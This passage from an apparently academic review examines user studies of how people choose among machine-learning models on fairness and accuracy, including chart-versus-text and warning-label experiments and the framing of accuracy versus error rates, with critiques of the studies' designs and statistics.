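The move away from Model A is better justified, because A was less consistent and its performance varied more between groups. In one group of comments that mentioned a minority, it correctly classified 94.2% of the toxic comments but only 59.5% of the harmless ones, so it would flag about four in ten harmless comments.

Ten people still chose Model A after seeing the group figures, all because it caught more of the toxic comments about minorities. Ashktorab and colleagues regard this as a well-meant mistake and suggest adding more fairness metrics to prevent it. But protecting minorities from abuse and protecting comments about them from wrongful removal are both fairness goals, and Model A catches more abuse by wrongly removing more comments. More metrics would make that trade-off clearer, but they wouldn't show that these ten people had the wrong priorities.

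Participants also disagreed about the sentences. Most thought that changing the identity word should not change the verdict, and chose B because its verdicts stayed the same. Some of those who preferred A considered the sentences somewhat toxic and thought A was right to flag them. People who disagree about which comments are toxic may therefore choose different models even if they have the same view of fairness.

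### Content or order?

All 24 participants received the information in the same order, so the effect of the information cannot be separated from the effect of its order. They may have chosen Model B at the third stage because they found individual fairness convincing, because they gave too much weight to whatever they saw last, or because being asked again made them think the researchers expected them to reconsider. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that the early stages served as a tutorial and that testing for order effects would require another experiment.

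In the last stage, choices of Model B fell from 16 to 11. This doesn't resolve the question, because the effect of the sentences may have been wearing off, or participants may have found something new in their own checks.

A better design would randomise the order. If people who saw the sentences before the group figures still ended up preferring B, recency would be a less likely explanation. Another group could choose four times with no new information, which would show how often people change their minds just because they are asked again. Giving each kind of information to a separate group would avoid both problems, but would need many more than 24 people.

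The participants also differed from most stakeholders. All had some experience of AI, and half had work experience or formal education in AI fairness. Even so, several struggled to think of examples in the final stage, where they could test any comment or group they liked, and participants ranked the ready-made tests above the ones they had to write themselves. Lay people might need more guidance and might respond differently to the metrics.

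### Newer tools and the quality of the choice

Participants who use a tool may enjoy it and understand more without choosing better models. To find out whether their choices improve, researchers need a standard for a good choice.

One way to judge people's choice of model, beyond asking whether they were satisfied with the tool, is to check how well the model performs on other data. *VMS* (He, Raj and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for comparing models that predict how many days a patient will spend in intensive care. The tool shows each model's overall performance, its errors for individual patients and the information behind its predictions, such as test results. In a study with 16 people from the medical field, participants who explored a small dataset tended to choose the models that performed better on larger ones.

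Judging a choice of model by average error suits some decisions better than others. He and colleagues themselves argue that overall performance may not be enough, for example when a hospital cares most about predicting the stays of the patients who need the most resources. A doctor who chose a model because it predicted those patients' stays well might be judged by average error to have chosen badly.

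Formal user studies of tools for comparing models are uncommon. He et al. reviewed 16 earlier visual tools and found that only four had gone through one. The others mostly had case studies or interviews, which can show that a tool is useful to someone but not how well people choose with it. Twelve of the tools were for developers, and only two were both designed for users and formally tested. VMS is for people with some knowledge of machine learning, and two machine learning experts from the team stood in for its future users during design.

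*FairVizARD* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of choice, among algorithms that match passengers with drivers in shared taxis. The tool compares them by showing a day of taxi journeys in Manhattan on an animated map, with charts of delays and completed requests. The user study seems to date from about 2021, since the team demonstrated the tool at a conference that year and describes work published that year as coming after the study.

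Kumar and colleagues tested the tool with 18 volunteers who had graduate-level education and had all taken a course on algorithms. Each used both the tool and a dashboard of ordinary metrics, and ranked two matching algorithms by their fairness to passengers, drivers and the company. Of the four differences between the algorithms that participants were meant to notice, they noticed an average of 3.38 with the tool and 3.22 with the dashboard, or about three more observations across all 18 people. This gap is too small to show that the tool improves understanding.

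Unlike Ashktorab and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues varied the order, with half of the participants starting with the tool and half with the dashboard. People tended to find the second display they used easier to understand, probably because they already knew what to look for. The tool would therefore have looked better than it was if everyone had used it second. Those who started with the dashboard also finished the study nine minutes sooner on average.

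The map did help some participants notice things that the metrics left out. One saw that an algorithm served Inwood and Harlem poorly, knew that many Black people and other people of colour live there, and judged the other algorithm fairer for that reason. The dashboard showed statistics on how service varied between areas, but not who lived in them. An expert with 12 years' experience in ride-sharing said that the dashboard allows quick conclusions, while the map reveals patterns that people did not know to look for.

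Participants also differed on what to compare. For drivers, seven mentioned equal revenue and seven mentioned high average revenue, which may favour different algorithms. Participants generally paid more attention to averages than to the worst cases. Kumar and colleagues' own fairness metric, by contrast, is based on the worst case, the smallest share of ride requests that the algorithm accepts between any pair of neighbourhoods. An algorithm designed to do well on this metric might therefore do little for what most participants said they cared about.

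The study does not show whether the display changes people's choices. Kumar and colleagues expected each participant to rank the two algorithms the same way with both displays, but they do not report whether this happened. They also used different taxi data for each display so that participants could not simply repeat their earlier answers, so a changed ranking could have come from either the data or the display.

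When the choice of model depends on people's values, a tool should not be judged by whether its users agree with a single correct ranking. Yu and colleagues asked participants whether the tool had helped them find a model that represented their values, and their ratings averaged about 5.6 out of 7 in both views. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people could give a high rating after misreading the disparity figure or choosing a model that was less accurate than they realised.

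Researchers could instead check whether people's choices match their stated priorities. To test a tool, they could ask participants in one session how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, have them choose a model in another, and compare how often the choices match the answers with and without the tool.

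## Experiments on charts, text and warning labels

Yu and colleagues gave some people sentences and others a diagram, but pooled the two groups when reporting which models people picked. In the three experiments of *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues kept such groups separate. They showed the same kinds of model pairs in different forms and recorded which model people chose.

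### A fair model and a more profitable one

Participants imagined investing money with one of two models. The fair model had earned the same return for men and women. The biased model had earned more for one gender, and its average return was always higher than the fair model's. Gaba and colleagues treated the gap in returns as a failure of demographic parity. They told participants that more accurate models earned higher returns, so the return stood in for accuracy, but participants saw no error rates.

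In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. The researchers describe three extreme ways of choosing, which lead to these picks:

| Aim | A man's choice | A woman's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return for one's own gender | Fair model | Biased model |
| Highest average return | Biased model | Biased model |
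| Smallest gap between the genders | Fair model | Fair model |

A man who picks the fair model here may want equality, or he may prefer 50% to 40%. Rounds in which the biased model favours the participant's own gender are more informative, because picking the fair model then means accepting a lower return.

The returns were imaginary, however. Economists usually measure trust with games in which one player hands money to another, who may keep it, but participants here received the same pay whatever they chose. The results may therefore overstate how often people would accept a lower return on their own savings for the sake of fairness.

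### Experiment 1: text against bar charts

The first experiment had 1,326 participants, all U.S. residents recruited through Prolific. Each played 48 rounds in random order and saw the returns either in sentences or in bar charts throughout. Some invested for themselves and others for a client whose gender they did not know. The fair model returned 50% for some participants and 10% for others. In the 10% condition, the biased model could lose money for one gender.

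Participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time with text and 34.8% of the time with bar charts. When the biased model disadvantaged their own gender, they chose the fair model 63.3% of the time with text and 45.8% with charts. Since the biased model favoured and disadvantaged their gender equally often, this implies rates of about 36% with text and 24% with charts when it favoured their gender. Text therefore made the fair model more popular even among people who would have earned less from it.

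This gap is too large to be chance. Gaba and colleagues analysed the individual choices with a logistic regression and do not mention adjusting for the fact that each person made 48 of them. Without that adjustment, the analysis exaggerates significance, because 48 choices by one person are less informative than one choice each by 48 people. But even if each participant counted only once, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about six points, well below the 15-point gap.

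Gender mattered too, both the participant's own and the one that the biased model favoured:

| Share choosing the fair model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| For oneself, bias favours own gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| For oneself, bias is against own gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |
| For a client, bias favours participant's gender | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| For a client, bias is against participant's gender | 41.7% | 58.4% |

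Women chose the fair model more often than men in every row, and 48.7% of the time overall, compared with 35.9% for men. The first two rows also show the effect of self-interest, since only about one man in six and one woman in four chose the fair model when it meant a lower return for their own gender.

Participants explained their choice in 16 of the 48 rounds. Women more often said they had compared the gaps between the genders, while men paid more attention to the size of the highest return. Some explanations contradicted the choice, for example by giving low bias as the reason for picking the more biased model. The stated reasons are therefore only a rough guide to how people decided.

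Participants also chose the fair model more often when its average return was 10 points below the biased model's than when it was 20 points below. They chose it more often when it returned 50% than when it returned 10%, which suggests that people are more willing to accept a lower return for the sake of equality when returns are good.

### Why bars might favour the biased model

Gaba and colleagues suggest that people who see numbers tend to subtract them and so notice the gap between men and women, while people who see bars tend to look at the tallest one. The biased model always has the tallest bar because its average is always higher. In the sample pair, that bar is the 80% that the biased model returned to women.

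They also suggest that people look for the bar that concerns them, which would make charts encourage self-interest. The results fit this part of the explanation less well, because charts made the fair model less popular whichever gender the bias favoured. If people with charts had simply compared the two bars for their own gender, they should have picked the fair model more often when the biased model gave their gender a lower return. The results would make sense if people were drawn to the tallest bar, whichever gender it represented.

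The charts may also have led people to choose the biased model by helping them see that it earned more overall, in which case they chose it on better information. People can judge the overall height of a pair of bars at a glance, whereas readers of text have to add two numbers and halve the result. Another result fits this explanation: participants who did well on a short test of careful quantitative reasoning were less likely to choose the fair model. This is hard to explain if people choose the biased model mainly because they fail to do the arithmetic.

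The evidence for the mechanism comes largely from *Reasoning Affordances with Tables and Bar Charts* (Xiong, Lee-Robbins and colleagues, 2022). In the first experiment, 230 people judged from the results of a trial whether a skin cream made a rash better or worse. More patients had used the cream than had not, so the right answer required comparing proportions. With a table of numbers, 54.7% of participants answered correctly, compared with 35.9% with a bar chart. The most obvious difference between the bars pointed to the wrong answer, and chart readers did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

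This supports the idea that people rely on conspicuous bars, but it is weaker evidence about subtraction. Xiong and colleagues found that tables encouraged people to compare ratios, and they classed subtraction as a mistake on this task. They also tested tables, not sentences, and removed all numbers from the charts, including those on the axis, so participants may have done better with tables because only the tables gave exact figures. Broader research is mixed, and a review of 21 studies that they cite found little systematic difference between tables and bars in how accurately people decide.

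### Choosing for oneself or for a client

Participants who invested for a client were less influenced by which gender the biased model favoured. When it favoured their own gender, participants chose the fair model 38.3% of the time for a client and 21.7% for themselves. When it put their gender at a disadvantage, the figures were 50.1% and 59.0%. These shifts largely cancel out, so overall men chose the fair model 38.4% of the time for a client and 33.4% for themselves, and women 50.0% and 47.3%.

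Gaba and colleagues report that participants were 3.25 times more likely to choose the fair model for a client, but this figure is inconsistent with the percentages. The ratio of the shares who chose the fair model is about 1.15 for men and 1.06 for women. The odds, meaning the share who chose the fair model divided by the share who did not, differ by factors of about 1.2 and 1.1. The 3.25 most likely comes from a regression in which the effect of the client depends on the other variables. In such a regression, the client coefficient describes only one combination of those variables, perhaps men who looked at bar charts when the bias favoured men, and not participants on average.

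Choosing the fair model for a client may also reflect caution rather than concern for fairness. To someone who doesn't know the client's gender, the biased model in the sample pair is a gamble between returns of 40% and 80%, while the fair model offers a certain 50%. A cautious investor might prefer the certain return without caring about equality. Some participants said they chose a model because it was safe or reliable. Caution would also explain why participants investing for clients chose the fair model more often as the bias grew. Gaba and colleagues interpret this trend as showing a point at which people start to put fairness first. Researchers could separate the two motives by asking participants to invest for a large group, half men and half women. The average return would then be predictable, but the inequality would remain.

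The direction of the bias still mattered when people invested for a client. Female participants chose the fair model 58.4% of the time when the bias was against women and 41.6% when it was against men, although the client could be a man or a woman. They may have pictured a client like themselves, or they may have minded discrimination against women more than against men.

This comparison also calls for caution because the researchers seem to have recruited for some conditions separately, in which case the people who invested for clients may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the task. Of the 1,326 participants, 119 did not identify as men or women, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of these 119, 93 invested for themselves with a fair model that returned 50%, whereas random assignment to groups of equal size would have put about 30 there. The 93 people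 chose the fair model 64.6% of the time, more often than women (56.0%) or men (41.5%) in the same condition, but the display did not show them a return for people of their own gender.

### Experiment 2: other charts and other wording

The second experiment tested whether the result depended on the specific chart and sentence used. Half of the 410 participants saw eight phrasings of the text, and the other half saw four styles of bar chart. Some phrasings used frequencies, such as one in four, because people often understand these better than percentages. Some charts had horizontal bars, and some used blue for men and pink for women, which the researchers thought might draw attention to gender.

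Style and most changes of phrasing made little difference. The advantage of text had disappeared, as participants chose the fair model 42.7% of the time with bar charts and 41.0% with text.

Gaba and colleagues deny that this contradicts Experiment 1. To keep the second experiment short, they used only two levels of bias. The fair model always returned 50%, and the biased model returned either 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, or 35% and 85%. Experiment 1 covered a range of returns, and they argue that comparing a range with two points within it is not valid.

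The argument is sound, since text could matter at some returns and not at others, but it also limits what Experiment 1 can show. If each person in Experiment 2 counts only once, the margin of error on the difference between text and charts is at most about 10 points, so text could have been up to eight points ahead at these returns, but not 15. The effect in Experiment 1 must have come mainly from other rounds, or from some other difference between the experiments. Those rounds could be ones with moderate bias, or ones in which one gender lost money, since a loss may stand out more as a number than as a shorter bar.

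The two pairs come from the range used in Experiment 1, and the researchers have published their data, so anyone can compare text with charts at just those two pairs in the first experiment. If text was well ahead there, the difference in returns cannot explain why the second experiment came out differently. If it was not, the difference in returns could still explain the result. But stakeholders in practice choose between particular models, not across a range of returns, so in that case someone designing a display for one such choice could not assume that text would make people favour the fairer model.

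The small lead for bar charts is probably noise, although the paper reports it as highly significant. The researchers used bootstrap resampling, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing participants to see how much a result varies. They drew 100 samples and calculated the share of participants who chose the fair model for each combination of four pairs, 12 displays and two genders. That makes 96 shares per sample, or 9,600 in all. They then ran a significance test on these shares, and its 9,504 degrees of freedom (9,600 minus 96) show that it treated them as separate observations.

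The 100 samples all come from the same 410 people. Drawing 1,000 samples instead would have made the test statistic about ten times as large without adding any participants. The published standard errors are below a tenth of a percentage point. With about 205 people per format, the true standard errors are probably between one and three points, so a lead of 1.8 points is weak evidence of a difference between the formats.

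### When the fair model pays everyone less

In the pair with the milder bias, the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, both more than the fair model's 50%. Participants still chose the fair model 25.7% of the time. With the stronger bias, where one gender received only 35%, they chose the fair model 58.0% of the time.

The milder pair offers the same choice as Models D and E, where the equal model is worse for both groups, so it gives some idea of how many people would choose such a model in a setting closer to machine learning than the experiments on sharing money. Experiment 1 had similar rounds, including one in which the fair model returned 50% to everyone and the biased model returned 50% to women and 70% to men. The fair model gave nobody a higher return, but participants chose it in 33.9% of such rounds. When the biased model raised only the other gender's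 return, 69.3% of men and 41.4% of women chose it, so most women preferred equality to a gain for men alone.

The participants who chose an equal model that was worse for both groups probably did not all misread the figures, because Gaba and colleagues excluded anyone who got any of four test questions wrong, each asking for the better of two fair models. But some participants may have taken equal returns as a sign of a reliable model, and choosing equality cost them no real money. Developers who delete every model that is worse for both groups would still remove an option that a sizeable minority picked in this experiment.

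### Experiment 3: warning labels

The third experiment added the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" to some of the bar charts. The 209 participants saw the same pairs of returns as in Experiment 2. Each person saw charts with no warning, with the warning above the biased model, and with the warning above the fair model, in random order.

| Warning | Share choosing the fair model |
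|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model (correct) | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model (false) | 25.4% |

The significance test has the same flaw as in Experiment 2: it uses 4,752 degrees of freedom from 209 people. The result itself is more convincing because the shifts are large and every participant saw all three versions, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the shifts.

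The correct warning contained no information that participants could not see in the chart. It may have helped people who had overlooked the gap, or it may have made the gap seem more important by labelling it unfair. The experiment does not distinguish between these effects. A designer might welcome only one of them, since helping people notice the gap makes their choice better informed, while telling them how to judge it may replace their priorities with the designer's. Testing a neutral label such as "returns differ by 50 points" would help to separate the two effects.

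The false warning contradicted the chart, which showed equal bars for men and women, but participants still chose the fair model less often. They may have trusted the words more than the bars, as Gaba and colleagues conclude. They may also have assumed that the warning referred to unfairness the chart did not show, which would be reasonable if they trusted whoever wrote it. Either way, a mistaken label can turn people away from the model they would otherwise have chosen. The researchers advise designers to consult stakeholders at length before using such warnings.

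Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study, because they saw similar pairs with and without a sentence about unfairness. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Showing each participant only one version would reduce this risk.

Gaba and colleagues claim that correct warnings worked better than text, because 54.2% chose the fair model with a correct warning and 49.8% chose it with text in Experiment 1. But the first figure comes from two pairs of returns and the second from the whole range, a comparison they had just called invalid. Experiment 2 is a better benchmark because it used the same two pairs. Text and charts differed by about two points there, while the correct warning raised the fair model's share by 16 points.

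They also say that Experiment 3 confirmed the effect of choosing for a client. The shares were 39.4% when choosing for a client and 39.1% when choosing for oneself, a difference of 0.3 percentage points between two halves of a sample of 209. This difference is not evidence of an effect in either direction, and it makes the figure of 3.25 even harder to believe.

Warnings do not always change people's judgments or decisions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants made decisions with the help of a biased model. Telling them the model was biased, without any explanation, did not change how fair they thought its decisions were or how equally they treated men and women. In one version, the model discriminated indirectly, through the applicants' universities. When the researchers also disclosed that some of these were women's colleges, more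 participants called the model unfair, but their own decisions did not become fairer.

The two studies' results may differ because people could respond to the warning in different ways. An investor who sees a label on one of two models can pick the other, while someone with only one model to consult must work out which of its recommendations to overrule and by how much. If this is right, warnings should matter more when people choose a model than when they use one, but neither study tested both tasks.

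### Scatterplots against text

An earlier experiment also compared text with a chart, but it measured how fair people thought a model's inputs were, not which model they would choose. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. Participants considered inputs that an algorithm might use to predict reoffending or failure to repay a loan, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. For each input, they said whether the algorithm should use it and rated how fair its use would be from 0 to 100.

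Half of the participants saw the data as a scatterplot, with a point for each person. The others read a written summary that sorted people into three groups. Overall, participants who read the summary were more willing to include an input. The ratings averaged 77 for inputs that participants would include and 25 for those they would leave out.

Text made people more accepting of some inputs and more suspicious of others, which the overall result doesn't show. In the loan scenario, text roughly doubled the odds that people would include an input specific to the task, such as the size of the loan, but cut the odds by more than half for demographic inputs such as age.

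Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that scatterplots showed differences between groups more clearly. Confusion is another possible reason, since several participants said that they could not read the graphs. Confidence was lowest among those who saw separate scatterplots for people who repaid their loans and people who did not. Someone who cannot make sense of the evidence for an input may reject the input to be safe. The two displays also differed in detail, since the text summarised the data while the scatterplot showed thousands of individual points.

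These results neither confirm nor contradict those of Gaba and colleagues, because a bar chart with four bars is much easier to read than a scatterplot, and a person can think an input is unfair without knowing which of two models to prefer. The studies do agree on a difference between women and men. Women gave the inputs an average fairness rating of 53 and men 65, which fits with women's greater preference for the fair model in the investment game.

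### Studies since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the comparison between text and bar charts, or of the warning label experiment, between 2024 and late 2026. Newer studies cover the related question of how displays affect people's opinion of a single biased model, but their participants don't choose among models.

Some of the same researchers ran the closest follow-up. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommended loans far more often for men than for women. Participants saw seven applicants, each with a chart of how features such as education and sex affected the recommendation. People who understood the charts better tended to trust the model less, apparently because they noticed its bias.

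The researchers then changed one element of the display at a time. In one test, they added explicit values, which appeared when the reader pointed at the chart, to a chart from which readers had previously had to infer each feature's effect. Understanding rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. This gives some support to the idea that explicit figures help people notice unequal treatment. It also suggests that designers may not have to choose between text and charts, since a chart can include the figures.

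In another test, Kaufman and colleagues compared a simplified display with one that had additional charts, using the same model for both. People who saw the additional charts perceived less bias and trusted the model more. Their trust was 0.20 standard deviations higher, almost half the 0.44 increase from replacing the biased model with a fairer one.

Self-interest had a stronger effect than either. Participants trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they thought it would rightly refuse them one. This fits the investment game, where people tolerated bias far more when it favoured their own gender.

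More information can also mislead people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which is high but below the 94.8% a model would get by predicting that everyone passes.

The 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked.

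People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the simplest display did. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust, but people who saw them rated the model's fairness between races at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 or just under among people who did not. Of the 28 people who saw the simplest display, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

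The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. Correll and colleagues also did not offer participants a second model. People might choose one model over another only because its display is fuller, but to test this, researchers would have to vary each model's display separately.

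## Experiments on accuracy or error wording and on context

People can react differently to two descriptions of the same facts, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981. Metric elicitation, however, assumes that a person's choice of model does not depend on whether the researcher displays "95% right" or "5% wrong". Several experiments have found that people react differently to the two wordings when deciding whether to follow a single AI system's advice. There is less evidence on how people choose among several systems, and the most direct experiment found no clear effect of wording.

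### What framing theory predicts

The psychologists Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted framing effects into three types in 1998. One type concerns choices between safe and risky options, and the other two are relevant here. Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms. For example, people rate beef more highly when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. In goal framing, a message that urges people to act, such as advice to attend a health screening, describes either what they gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. The version about losses tends to persuade more.

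Attribute framing predicts that error wording makes each candidate model look less competent. This need not change which model people choose, because in the logit formula, lowering every candidate's value by the same amount leaves the odds between them unchanged. Goal framing, however, predicts that error wording will change the choice. Error rates draw attention to avoiding mistakes, so people who see them should give up more of other qualities to get the most accurate model.

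Arithmetic gives another reason to expect this. Suppose three systems are right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time:

| Step | In accuracy wording | In error wording |
|---|---|---|
| From the first system to the second | 75% to 85%, a gain of 13% | 25% to 15%, a cut of 40% |
| From the second system to the third | 85% to 95%, a gain of 12% | 15% to 5%, a cut of 67% |

A system with 95% accuracy makes ten fewer mistakes in every 100 cases than one with 85% accuracy. In terms of accuracy, this looks like a gain of about an eighth, but in terms of errors, which fall from 15% to 5%, it looks like a cut of two thirds. The wording should not matter to people who compare the number of mistakes, but people who compare proportions should prefer the more accurate system much more strongly when they see error rates.

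### A choice among three systems

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), tested whether this happens. Their 468 participants, recruited through Prolific and mostly from the United Kingdom, imagined being deployers who had to select a system for their organisation. All three systems were already on the market, and the more accurate ones were less transparent:

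| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accurate | 25% errors | Full |
| B | 85% accurate | 15% errors | Partial |
| C | 95% accurate | 5% errors | None |

Half of the participants saw the accuracy rates and half saw the error rates. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting loan repayment, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. They told some participants that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it, and told others that their choice would only contribute to the final decision. Everyone made one choice, which took about two minutes on average, and then rated the system they had picked.

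The average and spread of the choices imply that about a third of the participants picked each system. With accuracy wording, the odds of choosing a more accurate system were an estimated 0.81 times the odds with error wording (95% interval 0.58 to 1.14). Error wording therefore seemed to move people towards more accurate systems, as Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

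The researchers describe the effect as negligible, but the interval is too wide to support that. If a third of people choose System C with error wording, the estimate implies that about 29% would choose it with accuracy wording. The ends of the interval correspond to 22% and 36%. At the lower end, a vendor would lose one in three buyers, which it would care about. The researchers would have needed about 2,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the estimated one.

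A plausible reason for the result is that Hunsicker and colleagues stated each figure twice, first as a percentage and then as a frequency, such as 85 correct predictions in 100 cases. Readers can easily see from the frequency that the other 15 are wrong, which may have weakened the framing. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that error wording may make mistakes seem inevitable whichever system people choose, and so reduce the motivation to minimise them. Inattention is an unlikely reason, because the survey ended by asking whether the systems' performance had appeared as accuracy or error rates, and the researchers excluded people who answered wrongly.

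The wording did affect what people thought of the system they had chosen. On five-point scales, accuracy wording raised its perceived competence by 0.17 points and trust in it by 0.18, each about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who chose the 85% accurate system rated its competence 0.17 points higher than people who chose the 75% accurate one rated theirs. The wording therefore affected perceived competence about as much as ten percentage points of accuracy, although people who chose different systems may also have differed in how generously they rate things.

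Accountability had a less stable effect. Participants who had to justify their choice had 1.45 times the odds of preferring accuracy, although the researchers had originally expected them to prefer transparency. The effect was no longer significant without the about 85 people in the final sample who could not correctly say whether they had been in this group, so Hunsicker and colleagues decline to interpret it. Dropping so many people also makes any effect harder to detect, so it remains unclear whether accountability changes the choice.

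Differences between people mattered more than the wording. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust AI systems was associated with nearly three times the odds of choosing a more accurate system. The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.15, but its coefficient and interval both imply 2.9. People who like exploring technology tended to prefer transparency. The researchers measured both traits after the choice, so the choice may have influenced people's answers.

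### Wording and the advice of a single system

Experiments with one system have found clearer effects on behaviour. In *Does Attribute Framing Exist in Audit Decision Aid?*, Septiari and Goedono (2019) had 56 accounting students in Indonesia play auditors estimating how much of a company's customer debt would go unpaid. Management had proposed 600,000 rupiah, but the records indicated about 700,000. The students gave a first estimate, then saw a computer aid's recommendation of 750,000 and could revise their answer.

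Half of the students read that the aid was correct in 8 out of 10 cases, and half that it was not correct in 2 out of 10. Septiari and Goedono measured how far each student moved towards the recommendation:

shift = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

A student who moves from 700,000 to 725,000 has a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.33 with the positive wording and 0.18 with the negative wording. With 28 students in each group, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.13, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. The same researchers found a framing effect again in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids* (2020), which had 78 participants. Both a weak and a strong warning reduced the effect, but each of the six conditions had only about 13 people.

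The students, like the participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, saw frequencies, such as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases". They still responded to the wording, so frequencies may weaken framing but do not reliably remove it.

Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, added a group that saw no performance figure. According to Hunsicker and colleagues' account of the experiment, people accepted an AI system's suggestions most often when they read no figure, less often when they read that it was 80% accurate, and least often when they read that it made 20% errors. One possible reason is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so even a favourably worded 80% disappoints them. A vendor who publishes an honest accuracy figure could therefore lose customers to one who publishes none.

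In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, worded either as accuracy or as risk of error. Participants adopted the AI's biases less when the wording emphasised the risk of error. Lower trust is an improvement when the system is biased, so a display that raises trust is not necessarily better.

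Trust that comes from a description may not last once people use the system. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports University at Buffalo research in which describing an AI system as competent raised trust in it, but a single major error wiped out the gain. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants never saw their chosen system make a prediction, so their ratings may not reliably predict how much they would trust it after a month of use.

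### Would mixed wording change the choice?

The choice between accuracy and error wording may matter less when people choose among systems, because they see the systems side by side. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) explains why people sometimes prefer one option when they see both together and the other when they see each alone. Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little influence when people judge an option alone. Error rate is probably such an attribute for most people. Someone who sees only a 15% error rate may react to the unpleasant word "error", but someone who also sees 25% and 5% can tell that 15% is in the middle, and the systems rank the same in either wording.

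In *The role of negative features in joint and separate evaluation*, Willemsen and Keren (2004) report three experiments on options with both good and poor features. People gave the poor features more weight when they rated the options separately than when they rated them together. If error rates work the same way, error wording should lower a system's ratings less when people compare systems side by side.

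Hunsicker and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Error wording may have made all three systems look worse by the same amount, leaving the differences between them unchanged. The lower competence ratings support the simpler explanation, because the wording still affected people who had compared three systems. But participants gave those ratings on a separate page, when they were thinking about only one system. The earlier experiments also measured a different decision, whether to follow a piece of advice rather than whether to buy a system.

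The two explanations lead to different predictions when vendors use different wordings. To test them, researchers could offer buyers a 95% accurate system from one vendor and a cheaper, 90% accurate system from another, with prices set so that buyers split evenly when both vendors give accuracy rates. They could then randomly assign buyers to see accuracy rates for both systems, error rates for both, or one of each. In the mixed group, half the buyers would see the more accurate system's accuracy rate and half would see its error rate. Other groups would see only one system and decide whether to adopt it.

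| How people respond to wording | Both systems in error wording | One system in each wording | One system alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error wording lowers each system's appeal by the same amount | Buyers still split evenly | The system with accuracy wording gains | Accuracy wording raises adoption |
| Side-by-side comparison makes people ignore the wording | Buyers still split evenly | Neither wording has an advantage | Accuracy wording raises adoption |
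| People compare the figures as proportions | The more accurate system gains | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The mixed condition matters most. If accuracy wording adds 0.4 to a system's value in the logit formula, we would expect people to pick the system with that wording 60% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting that difference between two groups takes about 390 people per group.

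Another group could see a system with no performance figure next to one with a stated error rate. Kim and Song's result suggests that leaving out the figure would help the vendor, but a buyer who sees the other vendor's error rate may wonder why this vendor didn't give one.

### Medicine against hiring

In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, the intended use had a clearer effect than the wording. The odds of preferring accuracy over transparency were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. The paper describes these odds ratios as differences in probability, which overstates them. Among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the fitted model implies that 41% would choose System C in medicine and 27% in hiring, which is about 1.5 times as many. Use, wording and accountability together explained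 only about 4% of the variation in choices.

The contrast was much sharper in an earlier study that offered a similar choice, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The study used two citizens' juries, held in England in February 2019, with 18 members of the public in each. Over five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted on three systems. The most accurate system outperformed human experts but gave no explanation, while the most explainable one performed below expert level.

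| Use | Most explainable | Middle | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors' reasons suggest that the difference depends on more than how serious the consequences are. They thought kidney patients mainly needed to know that they had a match, and that the reason for it mattered less, whereas a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. They also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, which makes it less clear what accuracy means in hiring. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

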